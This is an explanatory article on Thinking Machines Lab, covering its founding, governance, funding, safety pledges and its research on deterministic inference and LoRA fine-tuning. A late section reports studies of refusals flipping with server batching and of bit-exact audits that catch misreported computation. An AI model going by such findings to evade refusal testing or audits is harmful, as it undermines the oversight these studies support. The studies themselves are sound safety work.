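# Thinking Machines Lab: its published research, its safety pledges and what each shows

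## The founding of the lab and its three safety pledges (February 2025)

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced it on 18 February 2025. The company builds AI models, sells a service that lets customers adapt models to their own needs, and publishes research on the methods behind both. On its founding page, it promised to publish its science and, in a separate passage, made three pledges about safety. The promise to publish and the safety pledges need to be considered separately when judging whether the lab's openness is evidence of a commitment to safety. The lab did not release its first model until July 2026, and much of its safety record begins then.

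### Founders, legal form and money

Murati joined OpenAI in June 2018 and became its chief technology officer in 2022, according to Smith (2025). She had previously been a product manager at the carmaker Tesla and led product and engineering at Leap Motion, a maker of hand-tracking sensors. She was OpenAI's interim chief executive for three days in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman. She left OpenAI in September 2024.

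Most of her senior colleagues came from the same place. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, lists five cofounders besides Murati, all of them previously at OpenAI:

- John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who helped design ChatGPT, became chief scientist.
- Barret Zoph, a vice president of research who had worked on post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product), became chief technology officer.
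- Lilian Weng had been a vice president of research with a focus on safety.
- Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz had been senior technical staff working on large-scale training infrastructure and evaluation.

Schulman left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic in August 2024 and left Anthropic early in 2025, according to Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025). The lab named 29 employees at launch. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted at least seven from OpenAI, which is consistent with Contrary Research's figure of 20 of roughly 30. Other employees came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French developer Mistral. Several of the founders have since left, including three members of the founding team who returned to OpenAI, as Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in January 2026.

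Murati set the company up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholder returns. This structure legally allows directors to put caution before profit, but does not require them to test a model for dangers or hold one back.

Who controls the board therefore matters more than the label. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*, reported that the terms of the first investment gave Murati one more board vote than all other directors combined. The founding team's shares were also to carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) repeated this detail, and the lab declined to comment on it. Okike, an investor, objected in the same article that such a structure "invalidates the core function of the board", since the other directors could no longer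 affect a major decision such as a sale. Under these terms, Murati could also delay a risky release against the wishes of every investor, or go ahead with one even if all the other directors wanted to delay it.

The investors paid close to $2 billion for this limited say. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that figure for the first, or "seed", round in June 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Accel and Conviction Partners took part. The $10 billion in the headline is a pre-money valuation, meaning the company's agreed worth before the new cash arrives. Adding the $2 billion gives the $12 billion used in Ghaffary's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026) and most other later accounts. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, and the government of Albania, Murati's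 country of birth, amended its 2025 budget to put in $10 million.

Later funding rounds are less certain because most reports describe talks. In late 2025 the lab sought up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* puts the top of the valuation range at $60 billion. The January 2026 departures threw that round into doubt, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. In March 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, and the lab agreed to deploy one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing hardware over several years.

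In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported new funding talks, initially for at least $1 billion. The outlet then corrected the sum to between $5 billion and $6 billion, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel in talks to lead and Nvidia supplying about half. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, traced the revised figures to Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its investors, and noted that the lab had announced nothing. In November, Стаценко's Russian-language report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* still described a $5 billion round as in preparation. If the round closes on those terms, Nvidia will be both a major supplier to the lab and one of its largest funders.

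### How a model is made, and what its developer publishes about it

Understanding the pledges requires knowing what the lab could share or withhold, including a model's weights. A language model processes text as tokens, or short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 500-token reply requires running the model 500 times. The weights are the learned numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Inkling, the lab's first model, has 975 billion of them.

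Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compares its prediction with the token that follows. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the error (the "loss") is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

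Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or rewards to change its behaviour. In the simplest version, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model on them with the same loss used in its earlier training. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* describes another method, reinforcement learning, as learning by trial and error. It needs no example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use both methods to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else with the same access can use them to remove those refusals.

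This is why it matters who holds the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, close accounts or change the model quickly. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. As Ghaffary notes, users do not get the training data or source code.

Developers also publish documents about their models. A model card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's properties, tests and limits. A model spec states how the model should behave, for instance when a user asks for medical advice or for help with a weapon. A safety framework is broader and sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what results would stop a release. Much of the testing behind these documents is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Alignment, a term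 used in the lab's pledges, is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

### The promise to publish

On its founding page, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that it planned "to frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code". One reason it gave was that knowledge of how to train the most advanced systems is concentrated in a few top laboratories, which limits both public debate about AI and people's ability to use it well. It also argued that scientific progress is a collective effort, so a lab advances understanding most by working with outside researchers. Finally, it said that sharing would "improve our own research culture".

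That last reason gives the lab grounds to publish even if no outsider benefits. Writing for strangers forces researchers to check their results, and scientists like to put their names to their work. Contrary Research quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that people there who liked research "are being forced to do product". A new company that needed to hire such people had good reason to promise that they could publish. This doesn't make the promise insincere, but a lab with no particular interest in safety could have made the same promise and kept it.

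The promise is fairly easy to check, because anyone can see whether the lab publishes posts, papers and code, and other researchers can try to reproduce the results. "Frequently" is vague, but a year without publications would plainly break the promise. The list does not include model weights. Axios noted on launch day that openness in the lab's work did not necessarily mean open-source models, and SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a report from the previous year that the lab's products would be based on proprietary models. The lab later released weights, which went beyond its February 2025 promise.

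### The three safety pledges

The pledges come further down the page, in a paragraph on an "empirical and iterative approach to AI safety". The lab's premise is that the best safety measures come from research combined with careful testing in real use, and that methods such as red-teaming and monitoring after release will carry over to more capable systems. That prediction may not hold, because testers find only the behaviour a model shows during testing, and a more capable model might do things in use that it never did in the test.

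A post on a faster way to train models would count toward the lab's promise to publish but not toward any of its safety pledges. The lab could also act on safety without adding to public science, for example by holding back a model because of a confidential test.

**A high safety bar, with maximum freedom for users.** The lab pledged to keep a high safety bar by "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users' freedom". If it keeps this pledge, each release should come with a model card that names the dangers tested, the methods and the results. Independent red-teamers should struggle to get serious help with, say, a biological weapon. The strongest sign would be a sacrifice by the lab, such as delaying or narrowing a release because of a test result. Signs of a broken pledge would include a model released without published tests, safeguards that outsiders defeat within hours,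 or known abuse that the lab does not act on. An absence of reported misuse proves little either way, since the public cannot see most misuse and a weak model has few harmful uses.

The two halves of the pledge conflict, because a filter strict enough to stop every request for help with a cyberattack will also block some security engineers' legitimate work. The lab gave no rule for balancing the two, so it could defend almost any policy, strict or lax, by citing whichever half supports it. It did not say how high the bar is or which kinds of misuse count. The pledge also covers only "released models", and the lab had none of its own until July 2026, so for the first 17 months nobody could test the pledge directly on a model the lab had made.

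**Sharing best practices and recipes for building safe systems.** The word "recipe" implies that another developer should be able to follow what the lab publishes. If the lab kept this pledge, it would publish accounts of how it filtered dangerous material out of its training data or trained a model to refuse harmful requests, with settings and results, and ideally what failed. It would count against the lab if it released models with safeguards and never explained how it had built them, or published recipes only for speed and low cost.

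But the lab said it would share these things "with the industry", which need not include the public. Its engineers could pass on safety methods in private meetings with other companies without outsiders knowing. Public silence is therefore weaker evidence that the lab broke this pledge than that it broke its promise to publish. The lab also did not define a safety practice. Better reliability makes a system safer in some sense, so a generous reader could count almost any good engineering post toward this pledge.

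The lab pledged to **speed up outside alignment research by sharing code, datasets and model specs**. This is the most concrete of the pledges because anyone can look for the items it lists. SiliconANGLE took it at the time to mean that the lab would release the code and other technical assets from its own work on avoiding harmful output. An outsider can check whether a dataset, such as one of deceptive model answers, is online under a licence that permits research, and whether each model comes with a spec to compare its behaviour with. It is harder to establish whether the sharing speeds up research. The best available sign would be papers by outside researchers who used the material and could not easily have done the work without it.

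The lab set no minimum for this pledge either, so one small dataset would technically satisfy it. It is unclear whether general training code counts. Alignment researchers can use it, but so can people who only want a more capable model, and its release alone does not show which group the lab meant it for.

All three pledges share some larger gaps. The lab introduced them with "we plan to" and gave no dates. It did not say what level of danger would be too high or what test result would make it stop training or withhold a model, which a safety framework is meant to specify. It appointed nobody outside the company to check its compliance and accepted no penalty for falling short. Another version of the founding page, where the lab also described the staff it wanted to hire, has the same pledges word for word and none of these details.

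## Why a model answers the same prompt differently (September 2025)

Thinking Machines published its first research post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, nearly seven months after promising to publish its science. *Connectionism*, the index of the lab's research blog, dates the post to 10 September 2025 and lists Horace He, working with colleagues, as its author. The post examines why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt with the same settings, a problem engineers call nondeterminism. Horace He found the cause, which many engineers had misidentified, then described a fix and released code for it.

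Some of the variation is deliberate. The program running a model normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. In practice, replies from commercial services can still vary at temperature 0. So can replies from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, even on a user's own hardware.

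### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A format with three significant digits can hold 1230 exactly, as 1.23 × 10³, but it rounds 1234 to the nearest value it can hold, which is 1230.

In that format, the sum of 1230, 4 and 4 depends on the order of addition. If 1230 and the first 4 are added first, the result is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If the two 4s are added first, they make 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

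Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same flaw. In one of the post's examples, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In another, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them 10,000 times in random order, and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Errors that small can still change a reply, because the program must pick a single token at each step. If two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits can swap their order. The program then picks a different token, and everything after it builds on that choice. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington compared replies generated one at a time with replies to the same prompts on a busy server. The paired replies usually matched for hundreds of tokens at the start, but after the first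 difference, most pairs diverged almost at once.

### The explanation the post rejects

A graphics processor (GPU) spreads each computation over many cores. According to the common explanation, each core adds its partial result to a running total when it finishes, and the cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the order of addition changes from run to run. An operation that works this way, called an atomic add, does exist and does make results unpredictable.

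However, the forward pass, which runs the input through the weights to get the next-token probabilities, hardly ever uses atomic adds. In a simple test Horace He offered, a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, and every result is identical to the last bit. Programmers can usually avoid atomic adds because there are enough rows of numbers to sum that each core can take a whole row. When several cores do share a row, the program can store their partial sums and combine them in a fixed order. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and one common routine in that pass does use atomic adds.

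*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely confirmed this on a wider range of models. With the hardware, software and batch size fixed, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. The exceptions were a few models whose weights were compressed to integers, where the routine for unpacking them used atomic adds. The post's claim that every kernel in a forward pass is deterministic is therefore slightly too strong.

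### How other people's requests change an answer

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Each operation runs as a small GPU program called a kernel, and fast kernels divide the work differently depending on the batch size.

On a busy server there are enough rows to occupy every core, so one core adds each whole row. If a row contains 1230, 4 and 4, the core adds them from left to right, rounding after each addition, and gets 1230. On a quiet server some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits the row. One core holds 1230, a second adds 4 and 4, and the combined total rounds to 1240. Each arrangement gives the same result every time, but users cannot see or control how many other people are using the server, so to them the answer seems to vary at random.

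These kernels lack batch invariance. A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for any given request is identical, bit for bit, in every batch that contains the request. Thinking Machines showed the failure by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1669.25. This is larger than the usual error because each output in the example is a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, that mostly cancel out. The failure does not leak the content of one user's request to another. In Cankaya's experiments, a request's output often changed with the size of the batch but never with the content of the other requests.

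### Three repairs and their costs

Operations that treat each number separately cause no trouble. That leaves three that involve sums: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, so that the values stay in a manageable range. It divides each entry *x*ᵢ by the square root of the mean of the squared entries and multiplies the result by a learned weight. Computing the mean requires a sum, and the lab's fix processes each token's list, or row, entirely on one core. This adds little time in large batches, because each core works through several rows. In small batches some cores have nothing to do, which Horace He thought tolerable because small batches finish quickly. Gond and colleagues found the lab's kernel up to 50% slower than SGLang's standard one.

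**Matrix multiplication** takes up most of a model's computing time. The kernel cuts the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which computes every number in it as a long sum of products. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers divides into only 64 tiles of 128 by 128. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 132 cores, so more than half would be idle. Standard libraries therefore split each sum between cores (split-K) or switch to different hardware instructions for small batches. Either choice can change the order of addition.

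The lab instead compiled one configuration and used it for all batch sizes. It reported a performance loss of about 20% against Nvidia's cuBLAS library, with especially large losses at very small batch sizes. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger gap on a matrix shape from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model, where the lab's kernel reached at best 194 trillion operations per second against 527 trillion, or 63% slower. They attributed the gap to the kernel's lack of split-K and newer hardware features. Horace He had already described the kernel as unoptimised.

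Attention, the operation in which each token draws on the tokens before it, was the hardest to repair. To avoid repeating work, the server stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. Attention then sums over all these entries. The difficulty is that the share of entries already in the cache varies, because a server may process a prompt all at once or in chunks, and it writes the reply one token at a time.

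Some kernels sum the cached entries separately from the new ones. Suppose such a kernel works in blocks of 32 and has 80 cached entries and 48 new ones. The cached entries need three blocks and the new ones need two, for a total of five. If all 128 entries were new, they would fit in four blocks, and the sums would round differently. To avoid this, the lab wrote the new entries into the cache first and then summed over one consistent layout.

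Another problem arises in long conversations, when the model is producing a single token that depends on thousands of earlier ones. The sum over those earlier tokens is then almost the only work that the GPU's cores can share, so leaving it unsplit would be very slow. Standard kernels set the number of pieces according to how much spare capacity the GPU has, so they might cut 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. The lab fixed the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 entries always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The post gives no separate figure for the slowdown from this step, but Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, later built an attention kernel on the same principle and got within 6% of the speed of the standard splitting method.

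The lab released its kernels in a public library, batch-invariant-ops, with an example of vLLM running deterministically, so outsiders could use most of the method immediately. The release left out the repair for long conversations, fixed-size splitting, which depended on changes that the lab said it would soon contribute to another piece of software.

### The lab's own experiments

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature 0 and with replies of 1,000 tokens each. The model gave 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels switched on, all 1,000 replies were the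 same. The test used one prompt and one model, so it doesn't show how much replies typically vary.

The lab measured speed by sending 1,000 requests for replies of about 100 tokens to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42, still 62% longer than standard vLLM. Horace He said much of the slowdown arose because nobody had yet heavily optimised the way vLLM handled the attention software the lab used.

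The last experiment concerned reinforcement learning. Developers usually use one program to quickly generate the model's attempts at a task and another to train it. Both load the same weights, but their kernels differ, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The mathematics of "on-policy" training assumes that the model learns from its own attempts, but in practice it learns from those of a slightly different model, which makes the training "off-policy".

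A standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.40, the weight is 0.8. KL divergence can measure how far apart the two programs' probability distributions are. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is the sum over all possible tokens of *p* × log(*p*/*q*), which is zero when they are identical.

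The lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without any correction for numerical differences between generating and training, the reward collapsed partway through, and the KL divergence spiked around the same time, near step 318. With importance weighting, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. In the third run, the lab used identical numerics for generating and training, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training also went smoothly. The experiment shows that a mismatch in rounding can ruin a training run. It is weaker evidence for preferring exact matching to importance weighting, since both worked and the lab reported only one run of each.

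### What others built, and what they corrected

LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, adopted the lab's kernels within two weeks. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with SGLang's two faster attention systems, compared with 61.5% for the lab, whose time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The two figures come from different workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. In one test of 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode gave 18 distinct outputs and its deterministic mode gave one. LMSYS also made replies repeatable at temperatures above 0 by using a seed, a number sent with each request that fixes the random choices. The same prompt and seed give the same reply, but a new seed can give a different one.

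vLLM's developers built a batch-invariant mode too. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for that mode, still described it as a beta feature in late November 2026, although the list of tested models had grown to several dozen.

Both programs inherited a limit that Horace He had acknowledged. Large models often need several GPUs, which split the weight matrices and then add up their partial results. The post did not cover those sums. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On one set of competition mathematics problems, ordinary inference with Qwen3-8B gave 12 distinct replies per prompt, and the lab's kernels reduced this only to an average of 7.87. The researchers reduced the number of distinct replies to one by arranging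 all the additions, within and between GPUs, in a single fixed tree. Together with the lab's kernels, this added 22% to 63% to the running time.

Gond and colleagues objected that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, though few requests need deterministic answers. In their test, a server handled 11 ordinary requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and the speed dropped to 415. They proposed generating tokens with the faster kernels, rechecking them in groups of a fixed size, and redoing any that differ. More than half of the requests in their tests never needed redoing. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a repeatable size. This works with most standard kernels because they process a request the same way wherever it sits in a batch of a given size.

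Later work suggests that most of the early slowdown came from the implementations rather than from batch invariance itself. Xin and colleagues noted that even when every kernel is batch-invariant, the serving program may choose between kernels based on batch size. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM prevent this by allowing only one conservative kernel for each operation. In their tests, those modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, with the largest slowdowns on overloaded servers. Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings when they tuned it for each workload.

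The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further and built batch invariance into the training and running of a leading open-weight model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's engineers replaced cuBLAS throughout and wrote two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order, one for when a GPU is fully occupied and one for when it is partly idle. They called the remaining overhead in generating replies negligible.

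*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the deterministic modes deliver what their names promise. It sets a stricter standard, requiring the same prompt and seed to give bit-identical scores for every possible next token, however the server batches the requests, divides up the prompt or reuses its cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. On Google's Gemma3-4B, the modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed in every category, including the basic one of changing the batch, where vLLM matched only 193 of 296 comparisons with one of its attention systems. vLLM's list of tested models includes the Llama 3.1 series but not Gemma 3. Qin and colleagues read these failures as limits of scope and not necessarily as bugs. Their own engine, which has a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran slower than the standard modes.

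New kernels can also lack batch invariance. AI agents now write many GPU kernels, and developers usually judge them only on correctness and speed. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance was relevant and found that 19 violated it. When they added automatic checks to three kernel-writing agents, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

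### Is exact matching worth it in reinforcement learning?

Several groups have repeated the lab's third experiment in other settings, with mixed results. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers matched vLLM to a training program called TorchTitan and trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The KL divergence was zero and the reward over 100 steps was higher than without matching, but training took 2.4 times as long. A similar model trained by Zhang and colleagues solved 73% of problems on the first attempt with exact matching, 68% with the lab's kernels alone and 60% with neither. Xin and colleagues chose a training recipe known to collapse. The standard version's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500, while the matched version reached 0.843 by step 600.

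Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, found less benefit from exact matching, which made training a 35-billion-parameter model 25% slower and brought no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps. Jiang still considered it useful for debugging, since it rules out one possible cause when a new training method goes wrong. He also pointed to a run by the hosting company Fireworks that collapsed at around step 20 with a KL divergence of about 0.013, while an exactly matched run remained stable. In a ByteDance study, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the mismatch alone can destabilise training.

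These results are consistent if exact matching mainly protects runs that would otherwise go wrong, since a short, stable run would then have little to gain. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* also reports stable training with a less demanding method, a form of importance weighting that caps the weights and leaves the kernels unchanged.

### What repeatability does for safety work

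Horace He presented the work as a way to improve scientific reproducibility and training, which leaves the lab's motives unclear. Most of the evidence that it helps with safety comes from other people.

The most direct evidence concerns refusals. A developer may test a model's response to a dangerous request on a machine handling few other requests, then serve the model to thousands of people at once. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. In the first study, on three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety results changed with the batch. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change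 more often than other answers. In that study, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching. The result changed in 22 of them under standard vLLM and in none under its batch-invariant mode. Because the cases were picked for their apparent sensitivity, the 22 in 55 rate can't be applied to ordinary prompts. But the test shows that the kernels were responsible, and that a developer can remove this source of error by testing and serving a model in the same batch-invariant mode. The effect is rare, so the gain is small for most models. It matters most when a developer compares two versions of a model whose refusal rates differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

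Audits could benefit more from reproducible results. If a treaty or a regulator required a company to report what it runs on its computers, an inspector could repeat a random sample of the reported computations. If honest results can differ slightly, the inspector has to accept near matches, and some false reports could pass as near matches. If results must agree bit for bit, any difference is evidence of a false report. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calculated that checking 3,200 records would give about a 96% chance of catching a company that misreported one record in a thousand.

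But such audits do not strictly need the lab's fix. Cankaya reproduced outputs exactly with ordinary kernels by recording the batch size at each step, along with the hardware and software. Batch-invariant kernels would save the company from having to record batch sizes, but they would also prevent an unreported change in batch size from showing up in the outputs, as it can with ordinary kernels. An inspector looking for hidden work on the same machines might therefore prefer ordinary kernels.

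Reproducing a strange output also helps engineers explain it. So far, reproducing outputs works best for single replies. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, from the documentation of the open-source training library verl, warns that fixed seeds are not enough to reproduce runs in which an agent takes several turns. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers appear only in these multi-turn runs.

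Repeatability can also mislead testers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference as a goal and for preserving the variety in a model's outputs. Setting seeds addresses part of this objection because it allows varied replies that are each repeatable. But someone who tests a prompt only once at temperature 0 may still mistake the result for the model's only answer. Users who run the model at a higher temperature will get other replies, and a single test would probably miss a harmful one that appears eight times in 1,000.

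A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through a Qwen model at three levels of server load. Under SGLang's standard settings, the final answers to 33 problems changed with the load. In its deterministic mode, no answers changed and accuracy was about the same, at 93.63%. The model gave the same wrong answers to 84 problems at all three loads.

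## When cheap fine-tuning matches full fine-tuning (September 2025)

Thinking Machines published two more research posts in late September 2025, both about training models. *LoRA Without Regret* appeared on 29 September, with John Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, as lead author. It compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in a model, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small pair of added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Schulman found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the user gets a few settings right and the dataset is not too large.

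Full fine-tuning is expensive mainly because of memory. For every weight, the training program also stores a gradient, which measures how a change in that weight would affect the loss, and running averages of earlier gradients. It often stores these at higher precision than the weight itself. According to Schulman, full fine-tuning therefore usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

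### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA in *LoRA* (2021). They hypothesized that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix has a low rank, even when the matrix is very large. A rank-1 matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For example, the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (4, 5) produce a matrix with the rows (4, 5), (8, 10) and (12, 15), all multiples of (4, 5). Adding *r* such products gives a matrix of rank at most *r*.

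LoRA replaces each chosen weight matrix *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter. *A* starts with random numbers and *B* with zeros, so *BA* is zero at first and the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning. The constant α controls the strength of the change.

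Hu and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose attention matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, or 150,994,944 weights each. At rank 4, *B* and *A* each contain 12,288 × 4 = 49,152 numbers, so the adapter for each matrix has 98,304 trainable parameters, about one for every 1,500 original weights. Adapting two attention matrices per layer cut the file saved for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

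After training, an engineer can add *BA* to *W* permanently, so the model runs at its original speed, or a server can hold one copy of the model and many customers' adapters. The second option is useful to a company that sells fine-tuning. Thinking Machines began doing so the next month with its Tinker service, so it had a commercial interest in showing that LoRA works well.

### The supervised experiments

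Earlier research had raised doubts about LoRA's quality. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They found that full fine-tuning makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times greater than typical LoRA settings allow, and suggested that this might explain some of the gap.

Schulman's team trained models from Meta's Llama 3 series and Alibaba's Qwen3 series, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The supervised experiments, in which a model learns from example answers, used Tulu3, a dataset for following instructions, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. The team tried a range of learning rates for each setting. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights, and comparing two methods at a single rate can make one look worse only because that rate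 doesn't suit it. The team judged the results by loss rather than by the quality of the models' written answers.

With high ranks, LoRA's loss fell nearly as fast as full fine-tuning's. With low ranks, it kept up at first and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed. On the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which Schulman thought might be random variation.

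Schulman attributed the slowdown at low ranks to limited capacity. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and that memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. By these figures, a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 0.70 billion parameters, could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. A rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, could memorise about 6 million tokens. These estimates are rough because a model can learn a general skill without memorising its examples. He listed a better way to estimate the required capacity as an open question.

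The choice of layers also matters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many later users did the same. But most of a model's parameters are in its MLP layers, which process each token separately between attention steps. In mixture-of-experts models, these layers consist of many parallel blocks, only a few of which are active for each token. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned markedly less than adapters on the MLP layers alone, both in these models and in those without expert blocks. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further.

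An MLP-only adapter of rank 128 did better than an attention-only adapter of rank 256, even though they have about the same number of trainable parameters (0.24 billion and 0.25 billion), so parameter count does not explain the difference. Schulman tentatively suggests that early in fine-tuning, the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on what the model learns, so LoRA can imitate full fine-tuning only if it covers those layers.

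LoRA also performed worse relative to full fine-tuning when batches were large, meaning that each weight update used many examples. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the two methods grew with the batch size, and raising the rank did not help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank as training continued. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so a user who chooses the batch size for quality loses little by using LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a similar decline on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. LoRA's best accuracy on mathematics began to fall at batches of 256, even with a tuned learning rate. In *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), changing only the batch size moved accuracy by more than 10%, enough to reverse the ranking of two LoRA variants.

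### Learning rate and computing cost

In Schulman's experiments, LoRA consistently worked best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. A sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. For runs of under roughly 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a ratio closer to 15. Because *B* starts at zero, changes to *A* have almost no effect at first, so a short run needs a higher learning rate to make progress.

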